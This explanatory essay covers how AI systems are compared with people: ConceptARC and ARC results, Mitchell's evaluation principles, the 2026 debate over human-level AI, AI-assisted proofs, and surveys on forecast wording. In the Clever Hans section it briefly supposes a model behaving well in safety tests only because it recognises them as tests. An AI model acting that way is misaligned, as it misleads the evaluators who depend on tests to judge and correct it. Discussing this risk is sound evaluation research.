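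The human figure is also uncertain, because for about 19 percent of people's correct answers, the stated rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be about a quarter, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because many people probably didn't bother to explain their rule, but the true gap could be noticeably smaller than it looks.

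A model's stated rule may also differ from how it reached its answer. When the researchers compared rules with grids, the two matched in more than 90 percent of cases, including cases where both were wrong. The rules are therefore informative, although a model could have produced the grid another way and generated the rule afterwards. When the researchers ran the same tasks three times, a model's rule fell into the same group every time in only about 55 percent of cases.

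### Newer models and new tasks

The ConceptARC study used models from 2025. Mitchell's group later ran a small experiment with a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on Chollet's original test and its harder successor. They replaced each number in the grids with an arbitrary symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark.

| Percentage correct in two runs | Numbers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
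| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 and 80.8 | 63.2 and 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 and 23.5 | 16.8 and 13.5 |

The symbols carry the same information, so Beger and colleagues infer that training had fitted the model too closely to the usual number format. That is plausible, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read accurately, which would be an extra demand like counting in the letter puzzles. Researchers could test this by asking the model to copy grids in both formats. If it copied both equally well, reading wouldn't explain the drop.

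Even with the unfamiliar symbols, GPT-5.2 scored close to the 64 percent on the first test that another study found for the average person on the same tasks. The experiment shows that the usual score was inflated, but not that the model was bad at the task.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, addressed the problem of familiar items differently. The ConceptARC tasks have been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on them. The researchers, who included some of Mitchell's colleagues, wrote a program to generate 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts. They checked all 1,600 by hand and corrected the 6.2 percent that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Each task has ten test grids, so a shortcut that happens to work on one grid is more likely to be caught on another.

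The tests covered only models with downloadable weights. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the grids right, while Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation, got 10.5 percent. But Qwen3.5-27B solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of tasks.

A model that gets 63.5 percent of grids right would get all ten right on about 1 percent of tasks if its successes were independent, and on about 63.5 percent of tasks if it always solved either all ten grids or none. The real result is in between, so the model probably had a reliable rule for some tasks and an unreliable one for many others. People would also make occasional mistakes when filling in ten grids, so it isn't obvious what a good human score would be.

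Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. These were similar for tasks that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the tasks' rules and settings were quite different. They clustered much less by concepts such as inside and outside. The models had apparently formed general concepts, though not mainly the ones the test was built around.

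None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessors on the third ARC test, so it might well do much better on these tasks too.

### Choosing the people

The choice of which people to compare AI with affects test results as well as definitions of "human-level" AI. UCLA undergraduates are younger and better at exams than the general population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends using a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting what percentage of them a system beats instead of just comparing it with the average.

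AI systems that do specialised work should be compared with specialists. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, and compares them with 24 people who had relevant research experience. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They then had the same computing power, time limit and AI coding assistant as the AI systems, so that the result wouldn't depend on who could program faster. They weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, because the test was measuring those skills.

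At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human score. This is a reasonable way to set a high standard, but it favours people if the AI gets only one attempt. If each of two experts independently has an even chance of beating the AI, at least one of them will beat it 75 percent of the time, even though the AI is as good as either of them.

Testing only a few people also makes the human average uncertain. If ten people average 70 percent on a test, and their scores typically differ from that average by 15 points, the true average for people like them could be anywhere from about 60 to 80 percent. With a hundred people, the range would shrink to about 67 to 73 percent. A model that scored 75 percent would be clearly above the human average with a hundred people, but not with ten.

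Readers can check these details only if developers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. If there was no human group, it asks developers to explain why and give another point of reference. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, had already called for more rigour in such comparisons.

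Critics of AI sometimes imagine how well people would do on a test instead of measuring it. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging a machine against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". On ConceptARC, for example, people scored 73 percent and o3 scored 77 percent. But the tasks were meant to be easy for people, so a reader who looks at a few might guess that nearly everyone gets them right and conclude that o3 did poorly.

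### Clever Hans and the bouncing climber

In a December 2025 talk at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, Mitchell made a broader case for changing how researchers test AI. According to the abstract of the talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, AI systems have beaten people on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggle with real tasks that need those abilities. She thinks one reason may be that AI researchers neglect methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

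*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists several reasons why benchmarks can mislead. A model may have trained on the questions, or on similar ones that let it piece together an answer. It may exploit accidental patterns in the test. Researchers usually report only accuracy, without checking whether the model gives the same answer twice or copes with small changes to the question. And a test that measures a general ability in people, such as a medical licensing exam, may not measure the same thing in a machine that can memorise far more.

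She proposes six principles:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in machines.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments that could rule it out.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Try to find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the failures, and publish results that don't support the original idea.

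Her best-known example for the second principle is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers, and in other trials hid the questioner's face. Hans failed in both cases. He had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

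Hans had an unusual ability, but not the one people credited him with. Safety test results can be misread in the same way when a model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

Mitchell's second example is a 2007 study of whether babies prefer helpful characters. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill while a second shape pushed it up or a third pushed it down. They almost always reached for the helper. In 2012 other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only when it had been helped. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the unhelpful shape, babies tended to choose the unhelpful shape. One of the original researchers responded with new experiments in 2015. In 2024 a much larger trial in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

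That dispute lasted seventeen years, and few AI models stay in use for even two. Mitchell complains that people dismiss critical results because AI is improving so fast. But an outdated result can't settle what current models can do, as the nested sentences show. The method stays useful for longer than the result, especially if researchers publish control tests that others can run on each new model. Models are also much easier to retest than babies, because a laboratory can run the same model thousands of times, changing one detail each time and wiping its memory in between.

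Mitchell was still making the same case in August 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an introduction to a podcast interview with her, reports that she set out the six principles again and thinks researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. By then she was also discussing recent mathematical breakthroughs made with AI. These are harder to attribute to a badly designed benchmark, because a new proof can't have been in the training data.

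### Should human thinking be the standard?

Mitchell warns mainly against crediting machines with human abilities they don't have. Millière and Rathkopf worry about the opposite mistake. They point out that researchers who study people use the distinction between performance and competence to explain away both failures and successes, whereas those who study language models almost always use it to explain away successes.

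They describe two forms of bias towards human ways of thinking. One is to treat every failure as a lack of ability without checking whether the test made extra demands, as happened with the nested sentences. The other, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a system has an ability because it works differently from a person. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add even if no human uses that method, whereas one that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't really add, because it would fail on a sum outside the table.

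Mitchell avoids the first mistake, since she argues that the picture version of ConceptARC underestimated the models. Her group's classification of rules is more open to the second mistake. One task was to recolour some squares depending on whether they were inside or outside a shape. Gemini's rule checked whether a square touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this as a shortcut, because it relies on neighbouring squares instead of treating the shape as an object. Yet a mathematician would define being outside a closed shape in much the same way.

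Claude's rule about code numbers, unlike Gemini's rule, would stop working if someone assigned the numbers to other colours, even though the task would be the same. This suggests that a better way to apply the sixth check is to test whether a rule still works when irrelevant details change, rather than whether a person would have thought of it. Mitchell already recommends tests of this kind in her third principle.

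She does have a separate reason to care whether machines think as people do. Her group argues that people will find it easier to work with AI and follow its explanations if it shares their concepts. That is a good reason to want humanlike AI, but a machine could still be very capable without humanlike concepts.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question the use of human tests more generally. They name five assumptions that researchers carry over from people to language models, including that benchmarks made for people are a good way to evaluate machines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* does compare machines with people, but deliberately only on what they can do, not how they do it.

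The risk argument depends less on how a machine works than on what it can do. Someone whose computer has been broken into by an AI won't care whether the AI used humanlike concepts. But predicting which other computers the AI could break into requires knowing whether it has a general method or a trick that works on only one kind of system.

### Jagged abilities

Even when people and AI are tested on the same terms, they have different patterns of strengths. Mitchell has pointed out that skill at one task is a better guide to skill at similar tasks in people than in AI. Webb and colleagues, on the other side of the letter-puzzle dispute, agree that the patterns may differ. They argue that there is no particular reason to expect abilities that go together in people to go together in machines, which develop in a completely different way.

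Even within one kind of puzzle, a single score can hide large differences in performance. On the new ConceptARC tasks, Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5 percent of the grids right overall, but 83 percent when the task was about the centre of something and only 33 percent when it involved counting.

Some of the apparent jaggedness in AI's abilities comes from testing people and models under different conditions. The models' weakness at nested grammar disappeared once they had a few examples, and much of the weakness at altered alphabets went away when GPT-4 could reason in writing and run code. But o3 still got fewer than a third of the picture grids right, even with code to help it. A list of what AI can't do therefore needs the same checks as a list of what it can do, and it should give the date of each test and the name of the model.

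## The 2026 dispute over whether AI has reached human-level intelligence

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues wrote in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, and called the evidence clear (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Many readers disagreed, and *Nature* published some of their replies. Nine months after the article appeared, AI systems helped to prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so much of the evidence on both sides is now out of date.

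To find out what the two sides disagree about, we need to establish what each means by "intelligence", check how they compare people with machines, and then state the disagreement without using that word.

### The breadth of one person

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen start from the common informal definition that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". A reader quoted this definition under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Erika Johnson, summarising their article for the University of California, writes that they require both breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those fields).

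They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, humanlike thinking or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these. They draw no exact line between people, who clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which clearly doesn't, but they think evidence can place a system nearer to one or the other. They sort that evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | What the system has to do | Had LLMs done it by February 2026? |
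|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Hold an adequate conversation and show basic literacy | Yes |
| Expert | Win gold at olympiads, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters | Yes |
| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and few people have either |

For the first tier, they could cite a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. A machine can't be more human than a person, so the test must partly measure how well a speaker matches the judges' idea of a human. The second tier is more informative.

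Chen summed up the conclusion as a conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". LeCun argues that even people lack general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set that view aside as coherent and interesting but too disconnected from most discussion of AI, though LeCun is one of the field's founders. Leaving it out does little to weaken their argument, because LeCun could accept the conditional and conclude that neither people nor LLMs have general intelligence.

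*Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer, and points out that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second phrase brings in other people's definitions. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires AGI to outperform people, so a machine with the breadth of one ordinary person would not qualify.

### Hawking, the oracle and the slow chess master

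Some critics say that a system without a body can't be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this didn't make him any less intelligent.

Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that Hawking had a body and acted for himself throughout his life. People who think intelligence needs a body usually mean that it needs feedback from its surroundings, and Hawking had plenty of that. His case shows that a mind can stay intelligent after losing most movement, but not that it could become intelligent without ever having acted on anything, which is closer to what Mitchell doubts.

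Another reader, Daniel Story, found it inconsistent to define general intelligence as the ability to do what people can do, and then call it bias when someone includes what people do with their bodies. If driving a car or folding a shirt is a "cognitive task", LLMs fail at a large share of cognitive tasks, and if it isn't, the definition covers roughly what a person can do at a desk.

Some critics object that LLMs have no goals of their own. The four accept that LLMs don't set independent goals and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them, but they don't think intelligence requires setting goals or acting unprompted. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which in their account gave accurate answers but only when asked. On this point, both sides describe the machines in the same way and disagree about what "intelligence" means.

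LLMs also need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. If intelligence means being able to do things, the two are equally intelligent. Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently someone learns, would call the faster learner more intelligent.

### Are people and LLMs comparable?

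The four say that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) says that this treats people and LLMs as comparable black boxes, when only people are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting text. Vannacci thinks this principle explains LLMs' behaviour without any need to assume intelligence.

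The asymmetry is real, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it solved a particular olympiad problem, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a person solved it. Vannacci also says that establishing general intelligence requires behaviour that the system's known mechanism can't fully account for. No computer program could meet that standard, because its mechanism accounts for everything it does. Humans would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

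The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument from the asymmetry. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not in a shop known to stock convincing fakes. Likewise, fluent conversation is good evidence of intelligence in a person but weaker evidence in a machine built to produce it.

Maudlin also argues that behaviour can't *define* intelligence, because a look-up table could hold a stored reply to every possible message and nobody would call it intelligent. No such table could exist, since a 30-character alphabet allows about 10^1477 messages of 1,000 characters and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. Maudlin says the table's size doesn't matter, and for a definition he is right. But we are trying to judge real machines, and a real machine that can handle so many different messages must be doing something other than looking them up. He adds that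 LLMs prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the claim in dispute.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* raised a different problem with the comparison. Chen and colleagues don't require a machine to match both the best physicist and the best number theorist, because no one person does. Yet the machine has read more than any person could and uses far more energy. The commenter compares this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have matched a bird. Unequal resources are a reason not to credit the machine with human efficiency, but they matter less to people its abilities could harm.

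### Test scores and flexibility

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that high test scores are not general intelligence, which they take to mean flexible and reliable competence in new situations, with goals that the system pursues by itself. Their paper, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is a longer version of another reply in *Nature*.

They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI. This is their weakest point, because the term has had several meanings since 1997, and the definition they cite from Legg and Hutter is of intelligence in general.

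Their evidence about behaviour is stronger. In one study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but gave confident verdicts on thin evidence, where people held back. In another, on medical questions, models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, which suggests they probably weren't basing their answers on it, and they became unstable after small changes. Results like these suggest that a test score won't carry over to a real clinic.

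They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This is weaker evidence about ability, because companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology and the estimate dates from 2025, when the models were much less capable.

### LeCun's test

LeCun went further than these critics and suggested that current LLMs aren't intelligent at all. In a 2026 LinkedIn post covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". On this view, a system shows intelligence when it solves a new problem without prior training, not when it draws on stored knowledge or practised skills.

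This is compatible with his claim that human intelligence isn't general, since a specialised mind can still cope with new problems. It also makes his view similar to Chollet's and McCarthy's.

But "without prior training" could mean that the system has never practised the particular problem, a standard that a good student meets in every exam. It could also mean that the system has learned nothing relevant. Nobody meets that standard, because even a baby reaching for a new toy has reached for other things before.

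### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject an assumption shared by many people on both sides, that all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. Any formula for scoring a machine's intelligence therefore has a rival, about equally plausible, that gives the machine a very different score.

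They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI's abilities are uneven and it makes mistakes that hardly any person would make. An intelligence can be familiar in how it behaves or in how it works. The Turing test checks only for familiar behavior, while Maudlin wants some familiarity in how the system works.

For example, changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have used such mistakes to argue that the classifier never understood anything. But a 2019 study found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, and this is not usually taken as proof that humans lack intelligence.

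Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that sceptics can't use one bizarre failure as evidence against a system's general intelligence, and that enthusiasts can't use one high score, such as an IQ result, as evidence of breadth. To see why, suppose we think someone is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics, and then see them get a very easy question wrong.

| | Strong ones who fail it | Weak ones who fail it | Chance of being strong, after one failure |
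|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 2 percent |
| AI systems | 40 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 44 percent |

The failure is nearly conclusive evidence about a person, because strong mathematicians hardly ever make such mistakes, but it is very little evidence about an AI system. Ten separate failures, each as informative as the first, would cut the chance for the AI system to about 10 percent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can therefore still make their case by collecting many failures of different kinds rather than relying on a few funny ones.

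### The proofs of November 2026

When the *Nature* article appeared, sceptics could reasonably play down AI's achievements in mathematics. AI had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but researchers quoted on Leiter Reports said the right expert could easily have solved any of those. Another commenter saw no evidence that LLMs could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect them to.

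On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains it by imagining that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x). The count of primes up to n would then differ from its expected value by roughly √n. If the hypothesis is true, the real count differs by about that much at most. Up to a trillion, that means an error on the order of a million in a count of about 38 billion.

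Aaronson's title is a joke about "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for LLMs that implies they only repeat patterns from their training text. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that several independent checkers had accepted the proof by the next day.

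On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a longstanding conjecture related to the P versus NP problem but concerned with algebra. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered them as "dual proofs". For a two-by-two grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, the minus signs in the determinant make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a 30-by-30 grid in tens of thousands of steps. The permanent of that grid has the same 30! (about 2.7 × 10^32) terms without the minus signs. The theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

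These results surprised even people who follow the field. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Do the proofs meet the third tier?

AI has now helped to make several breakthroughs, if a breakthrough is something that the best human minds had tried and failed to do. It is less clear whether they are "revolutionary". Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof probably contains one or the other, but nobody can yet say what it is. A number theorist whom Torres cites said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which is consistent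 with either a brilliant new idea or a very large recombination of existing ones.

Computer checks show that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians can't yet explain why, and finding out will take time. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this isn't a proof, because a proof has to give people understanding. Apart from the word "proof", little of that disagreement is about facts, and the remaining question is what mathematics is for.

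It is also unclear how much credit the AI deserves. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that AGI hasn't arrived, because an AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it.

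He is right that this proof was a joint achievement, but needing help is weak evidence against intelligence. Andrew Wiles needed Richard Taylor's help to repair his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Human guidance also can't explain all of the year's results, because OpenAI's models produced hundreds of new results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

AI therefore appears to have met the third tier in mathematics, at least for difficulty. Chen and colleagues never thought general intelligence required such breakthroughs. These results add depth to their case but hardly any breadth, since, as Williams remarks, a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

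### Do they pass LeCun's test?

Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so no model could have memorised a proof. If LeCun's test requires solving problems the system has never practised, Claude helped pass it on one of the hardest problems available. If the test excludes any relevant training, Claude fails because it had learned a vast amount of number theory, and Alpöge also fails because he had worked towards the problem since his student days.

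ARC-AGI-3 might be a better test of LeCun's idea because its environments are unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result there is stronger evidence of coping with the unknown than a theorem is, since mathematicians had already spent 167 years working toward the theorem. On the stricter reading, though, Astra's training still counts against it.

Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. LeCun responded to the proof by joking that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Specialised systems do drive cars, so he presumably meant models like Claude.

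The joke is a fair objection to the word "superintelligence", because an AI that is far better than people at nearly everything should be able to learn to drive. But it doesn't work as evidence that LLMs lack intelligence, because it describes one failure in one area, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why that shows so little. The joke is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's own case for specialised AI.

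### What the proofs leave open

The proofs don't answer the objections about bodies, goals or slow learning. Claude still had no body, and Alpöge chose the problem. The proofs also would not persuade Vannacci or Maudlin, who object to inferring intelligence from a machine's output, however impressive.

They do weaken the claim that LLMs can only make small variations on what they have read. Someone can still call the Riemann proof recombination, but then recombination can solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not, and we can no longer infer much from the label about what LLMs can't do.

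The argument about flexibility has narrowed. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an amazing feat that didn't generalise to much else. The comparison is unfair because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and essays. His better argument is that medicine and business have nothing like the tools available in mathematics, where Lean can check every step of a proof and mathematicians had spent years building a library of over two million lines for it to draw on.

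Marcus is unimpressed by AI and Eliezer Yudkowsky is worried about it, but they agree that AI does best where someone can check the answer. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky writes that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He thinks this includes making better AI, which is the one skill that Good's argument about runaway improvement depends on. He and Marcus disagree about how much of what matters can be checked.

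### The dispute without the word

Most of these writers agree that LLMs converse well, solve problems that few people can, and sometimes make mistakes that a child wouldn't. If they couldn't use the words "intelligence", "general" or "AGI", Vannacci would have the least left to dispute, because his objection is about how to describe this behaviour. The others would still expect different things from the same machines.

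| Party | What intelligence means | Verdict on LLMs | What is left without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Doing almost all the cognitive tasks that one person can, with breadth and depth | They have general intelligence if people do | Whether strong results in many fields carry over to ordinary work |
| Vannacci | No definition, but the human mind is the model for the concept | Not shown, because their mechanism explains what they do | Very little, unless knowing the mechanism helps to predict where they will fail |
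| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Flexible, reliable and self-directed competence in new situations | Not generally intelligent | How often LLMs fail when conditions change and nobody is there to correct them |
| LeCun | Solving new problems without prior training | Not intelligent | Whether LLMs can learn unfamiliar skills quickly, especially physical ones, or whether that takes a different design |
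| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Achieving goals in many environments by using information, with no single scale | Strange, and impossible to rank against people without arbitrary choices | Which abilities go together in AI, and so what one success or failure predicts |

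## Measuring how much disagreement is left once the words are agreed

Surveys and organised debates can give some idea of how much of the argument about machine intelligence is only about words, which a handful of examples can't show. Researchers can ask one question in two wordings and see whether the answers change, or give both sides the same definition and see whether they still disagree.

### How researchers use the word

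In *Survey*, a call for respondents, Heinrich (2024) complained that papers rarely specify what they mean by "intelligence", so researchers "often talk past each other". He and three colleagues, led by Bertram Højer, then questioned 303 researchers from several disciplines. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *What Defines Intelligence?*, the respondents broadly agreed on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence. Only 29 percent thought that current language systems were intelligent.

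Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis had earlier asked people in several professions to rate existing definitions of intelligence. The highest-rated definition of machine intelligence was Pei Wang's, which describes it as adapting to one's surroundings with insufficient knowledge and resources. Even so, only somewhat more than half of the respondents agreed with it.

People who agree on the criteria for intelligence evidently don't always agree about machines. Two people can both require reasoning and still disagree about how much a model has to show, or whether it has shown any. Neither survey shows how often such differences affect what people think about the risk.

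### One forecast in two wordings

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. It asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. It assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same views.

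Each person gave three dates with a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

The order is as odd as the size of the gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, not 69 years later. Two previous surveys had found the same thing, so the result wasn't a fluke. The first, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents.

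| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. People may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". They may also have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, although the question was only about what would be feasible. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about a surgeon's day may make full automation seem further off.

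The survey respondents were not arguing with each other, but a journalist who interviewed one researcher from each group could have reported a 69-year disagreement even if both expected the same future.

Even with the same definition, the form of the question affected the answers. People who named a year for a given probability put the date for tasks 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

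Wording also affected the estimates of risk, though less. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents were asked for the chance that this would happen *because people could not control the AI*, and their median was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. In another study that Grace and colleagues mention, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

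Only 15 percent of the people invited took part, and AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey. The survey is therefore a poor guide to when AI will reach a milestone, but its random assignment makes it good evidence of how wording affects answers.

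### A more exact definition

A newer survey used a much more specific definition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that

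- beats the 90th percentile of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation,
- does so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it did arrive. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

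This is later than the 2047 that AI Impacts found for tasks, even though this survey's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The experts had also seen about two and a half more years of rapid progress. The two surveys had different respondents, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But because the wording did differ, their dates should not be quoted as answers to the same question.

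An exact definition didn't remove every ambiguity. The panel had to estimate the chance that *most panelists would agree* that AGI existed, which depends on how panelists will use the word as well as on what the machines can do. An earlier report on the panel had presented a similar question as a plain forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected it after a reader objected, according to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected version says the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to decide that AI by 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. That is different from a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, because someone certain of slow progress could still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid.

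### Experts who don't know the terms

Some researchers might disagree because they haven't heard the other side's arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses. About two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Two from each list show the pattern.

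| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem (getting AI to pursue what people want) | 33% |
| Instrumental convergence (different final goals leading to the same intermediate ones) | 63% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model that errs least on the training data) | 43% |

The study's abstract mistakenly states that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

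People who knew the safety terms worried more. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

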